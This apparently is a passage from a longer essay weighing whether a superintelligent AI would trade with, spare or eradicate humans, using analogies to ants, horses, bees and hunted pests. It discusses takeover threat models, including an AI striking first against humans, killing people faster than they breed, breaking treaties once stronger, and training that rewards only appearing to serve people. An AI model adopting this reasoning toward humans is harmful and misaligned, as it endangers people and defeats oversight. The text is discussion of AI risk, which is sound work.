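When someone suggests that an advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common answer is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, disagrees with the usual explanation for this, which is that ants have nothing to offer. She lists many jobs that ants could do, including cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks inside walls and chasing other insects off crops.

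Grace estimates the cost of one such job, cleaning the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises their pay to $5 a day to attract them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the crumbs on the cafeteria floor weigh less than 50 grams. The ants could clean it for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

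People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the pay to them. They also can't offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, though both sides would gain. An AI could talk to people, so Grace thinks the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply to trade between AI and people. She concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans can at some point, but perhaps not at the same time as they become very powerful.

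One commenter replied that communication is only one of four conditions for trade with ants. The ants would also have to keep their bargains and do some tasks reliably, and people would have to be unable to build anything that did those tasks with fewer resources. The commenter thinks humans would fail the last condition, because a superintelligence could replace any human worker with something that used fewer resources.

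Economists might object that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, a result known as comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could make 1,000 machines or 1,000 meals in a day, and a person could make one machine or ten meals. The AI gives up one machine for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a machine. If the AI buys meals from the person for half a machine each, both gain.

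But this result assumes that the person keeps the land and energy needed to live and work. The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's objection that the law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that horses "won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out." The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but tractors did the work more cheaply, and the land that grew their feed could grow something else.

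People, too, could stop being worth keeping for their work. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops store at most about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them as food, so growing a person's food takes at least 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land could turn that sunlight into about 2 kilowatts of electricity. If we ignore the cost of building the panels and machines, an AI that valued people only for their work would keep a person only if they did more for it than machines running on that electricity could.

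Another commenter observed that people already communicate with some useful animals but own them instead of trading with them. Even if a film dog's trainer earns millions of dollars, the dog gets only a biscuit. If dogs are disobedient, people breed more obedient ones.

Even people with full command of language have not always been treated fairly. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but did so mostly to give orders. European colonists traded widely with Native Americans for furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted their shell beads as legal tender. The colonists still took most of the Native Americans' land, which they wanted more than the trade.

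These replies are weaker against Grace's simplest example than against her cafeteria example. An offer to spare people if they move out of the way can make sense even if they do no job better than a machine. It is worth making whenever killing them would take more effort than moving them and making sure they stay away. Unlike wolves or rats, people could understand such an offer and act on it.

### How long would humans be useful?

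Brennan-Marquez imagines a group of intelligent bees in 10,000 BC who worry that humans will one day wipe them out. The danger is real, but the bees overestimate it because they don't foresee how valuable their pollination will be to farmers. He thinks people may be making a similar mistake about AI. A superintelligence might employ people to find rare plants, train robots or teach it about emotions and art. It might also spare them in case they turned out to be useful later.

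The argument's weak point is that farmers need bees only because they have no cheaper way to pollinate most insect-dependent crops. If farmers had tiny machines that did it better, beekeepers would lose most of their pollination income, and the bees would depend on people who like honey or bees. A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at inventing substitutes. It might recognize humans' usefulness sooner than Mao's planners recognized that of sparrows, but it would also recognize sooner when humans were no longer useful.

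In *We don't trade with ants*, a discussion of Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that human bodies are the best possible equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their work would inevitably phase them out. Another participant replies that AI currently depends on people for everything, and that he has yet to hear how it would end this dependence.

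Both claims can be true at different times. An AI that needed people to run power stations and chip factories would be foolish to kill them, but that need would protect them only until robots could do the work. Bensinger doubts there will be even a brief period when an AI is strong enough to take control but still benefits from keeping people alive. That seems too confident, because an AI might gain control of computer networks or governments well before it had enough robots to replace the world's workers.

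Useful animals also don't necessarily live well. Beekeepers breed bees for their own purposes, calm them with smoke, replace their honey with sugar syrup and destroy diseased colonies. The honeybee's usefulness also does little to help the thousands of wild bee species. An AI that found people useful might want only a few of them, or want them to be very different.

### Opposition and agreement

Wolves could not know about the offices of the Biological Survey or attack them. Before a superintelligence acted, humans could find out what it was planning, cut off its electricity or try to build a rival. They could also learn from an attack and warn others. The goats on Raoul Island learned to avoid hunters and dogs, but none of them could work out how the hunters were finding the others and warn them. In these respects humans would be more dangerous than any pest, and an AI that expected to win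 would have more reason to remove them.

In other respects humans would be easier to eradicate. Hunters may have to kill 46 per cent of a feral pig population every year to stop it growing. Even the fastest-growing countries have increased their populations by only about 4 per cent a year, so an AI that killed slightly more than that share each year would eventually eliminate humanity. Most people also depend on farms, electricity and transport that they couldn't quickly replace, whereas rats can live on almost anything. The last survivors might be much harder to find than the last rats, since they would know they were being hunted, but they would breed far more slowly.

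The abilities that make people dangerous also let them make agreements. Another commenter on trade with animals imagines offering mosquitoes stored blood if they stop biting people. Both sides would gain, but no mosquito can agree to this or make the others comply. Governments can agree to a treaty, let inspectors in and punish citizens who break it.

Such an agreement would be most valuable when an AI could probably defeat humanity but still had something to fear from it. The middling AI in the earlier table would lose 20 per cent of what it could achieve if it left people in place, but only 4 per cent on average if it tried to remove them. If people could reduce the 20 per cent to less than 4, for example by giving up their most advanced chips, an attack would not be worthwhile even for an AI that didn't care about them at all.

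Some people would try to break the agreement. One of Grace's readers guesses that between 0.1 and 20 per cent of people, depending on the population, would take an order to leave or die as an insult and devote themselves to sabotage. The threat they posed would depend on what a few of them could do, and especially on how much hardware they would need to build a rival.

People would also need some reason to expect the AI to keep its side of an agreement. The United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations once settlers wanted more land and the nations could no longer retaliate effectively. A superintelligence might also break its agreements as it became more powerful, although people would then be less of a threat to it.

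### Would an AI trained by humans care about them?

Americans brought wolves back to Yellowstone partly because they had come to value them, though the wolves had done nothing deliberate to cause this. But humans are making the AI systems that might one day have power over them. One participant in the debate about ants imagines that ants had designed human brains so that people found ants as lovable as puppies and harming one felt like touching a hot stove. Those ants would have little to fear, and AI developers are trying to do something similar.

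People disagree about whether developers can make AI systems kind. Optimists point out that today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are not a random choice from all possible minds, and many already respond to people with apparent empathy. Developers can also show a model many examples of kindness without having to define it exactly. Barnett expects AI systems to share many human concepts and to be constantly inspected and selected by people who want to be able to trust them.

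Others reply that imitating concern is different from having it. An actor can play a loving father without loving the child. Training rewards a system for behaviour that people approve of, and they may approve equally of an AI that does what they want and one that only makes them think it does. Empathy may also be hard to extend to a very different mind. Most people would be unsure what it means to have empathy for an ant colony.

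The hopeful argument could also fail even if an AI does learn human values. Human writing contains a great deal of concern for people, but also Bailey's instructions for pulling wolf pups out of their dens with a hook. Humans mostly reserve their strongest concern for other humans. An AI that learned their values might treat humans as people treat each other, or it might learn that it is acceptable for more capable beings to poison less capable ones that get in their way.

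Dogs are some evidence for the hopeful view. People favoured friendly animals for thousands of years, and so turned a predator into an animal that often seems attached to its owner. But dogs have never been more intelligent or powerful than their breeders, who could always get rid of an animal that bit. So we can't infer from dogs' good behaviour what a bred or trained creature would do once nobody could control it.

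Unlike any pest, humans have an opportunity to shape the values of the more powerful side. But nobody has yet shown that training can reliably produce concern for people, or that this concern would last.

### If ants had tried to control humans

Even if people trained a superintelligence to serve them, it might not help them much, because they might not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' interests. He describes several versions of this world through the memoirs of humans who live in it.

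In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants, so they build vast farms to supply more anteaters to kill, and release the animals next to ant colonies. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants would have been better off without human help, but they couldn't have forbidden anteater farms in advance, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

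The ants could avoid this by allowing humans to take only actions that ants recognise. When a fungus starts killing the colonies, the humans identify it and lead infected ants away from healthy ones. They aren't allowed to develop a drug against it, because no ant could understand that, and many colonies die. In another version, humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease.

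Giving the humans more freedom causes different problems. In one memoir, they are allowed to do anything except change the anthill, which is sacred. They cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, but the ants never leave Earth, though they might have wanted to. In another memoir, a council of humans tries to decide what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. The council concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster.

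Conitzer admits the comparison fails in several ways. Humans and ants both evolved, and ants could never have brought about their situation, whereas people build AI. The comparison also assumes that a superintelligence would understand important things that people could never learn. He thinks this is plausible and suggests quantum physics may already be near the limit of human understanding. But physicists can make accurate predictions with quantum theory even though they still struggle to picture what it describes, so people may be able to make sensible decisions about some ideas they can't fully grasp.

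Grace points out that trade doesn't require the weaker side to understand everything the stronger side does. If ants understood only "go over there and we won't kill you", that would save many of their lives. Humans could understand far more. Humans' limited concepts are therefore a bigger obstacle to controlling what a superintelligence does with the world than to staying out of its way.

### An agent with greater reach

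People have deliberately wiped out very few species, partly because clearing an animal from one area was usually enough. Animals that lived only on one island, such as the thylacine, had no refuge. If a superintelligence had interests all over the Earth, humanity would likewise have no refuge, because almost everyone lives on Earth.

The low count also reflects the limits of people's abilities. If people had wanted to eliminate 40 species but had managed to eliminate only four, an agent with the same wishes and much greater abilities might have eliminated all 40. That would still be a tiny share of all species, because most never caused people any trouble, but the small share would not make humans safe if they were among the few species that caused trouble for a superintelligence.

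Brennan-Marquez argues that greater ability would not by itself make eradication more likely. A technology that could instantly kill whole schools of jellyfish might also let a diver deal with just one jellyfish, and then nobody would need to kill the rest. A superintelligence would similarly find it easier both to kill people and to avoid them. This is a good reason not to infer that it would exterminate humans just because it could.

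His argument is weaker for deaths that an AI causes as a side effect. As technology improved, people cleared more forests and ploughed more land, and many species died out without anyone wanting them to. Ants mostly survive human neglect, partly because humans also need air, water and plants and so have some reason to preserve them. Machines might not need any of these, so neglect by a superintelligence could be much more dangerous for humans than human neglect is for ants.

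The table compares humans facing a superintelligence with animals facing humans.

| Feature | Animals facing humans | Humans facing a superintelligence | Effect on humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Very limited | Could understand demands and make offers | Safer |
| Usefulness | Lasts until people have a cheaper substitute | Might end once robots could replace workers | Safer at first, then perhaps no safer |
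| Planned resistance | Almost none | Could strike first or build a rival | Less safe if the AI expects to win |
| Agreements | Can't make or enforce them | Can make them and punish those who break them | Safer while both sides have something to lose |
| Breeding | Often fast enough to replace heavy losses | Slow | Less safe |
| Refuge elsewhere | Common, except for island species | Almost none beyond Earth | Less safe |
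| Influence over the stronger side's values | Mostly unintended | People choose how to train the AI | Safer if training produces lasting concern |
| Understanding of the stronger side | Very little | Enough to bargain, perhaps not enough to direct it | Safer |
| Shared physical needs | Air, water and living things | Perhaps none of these | Less safe |
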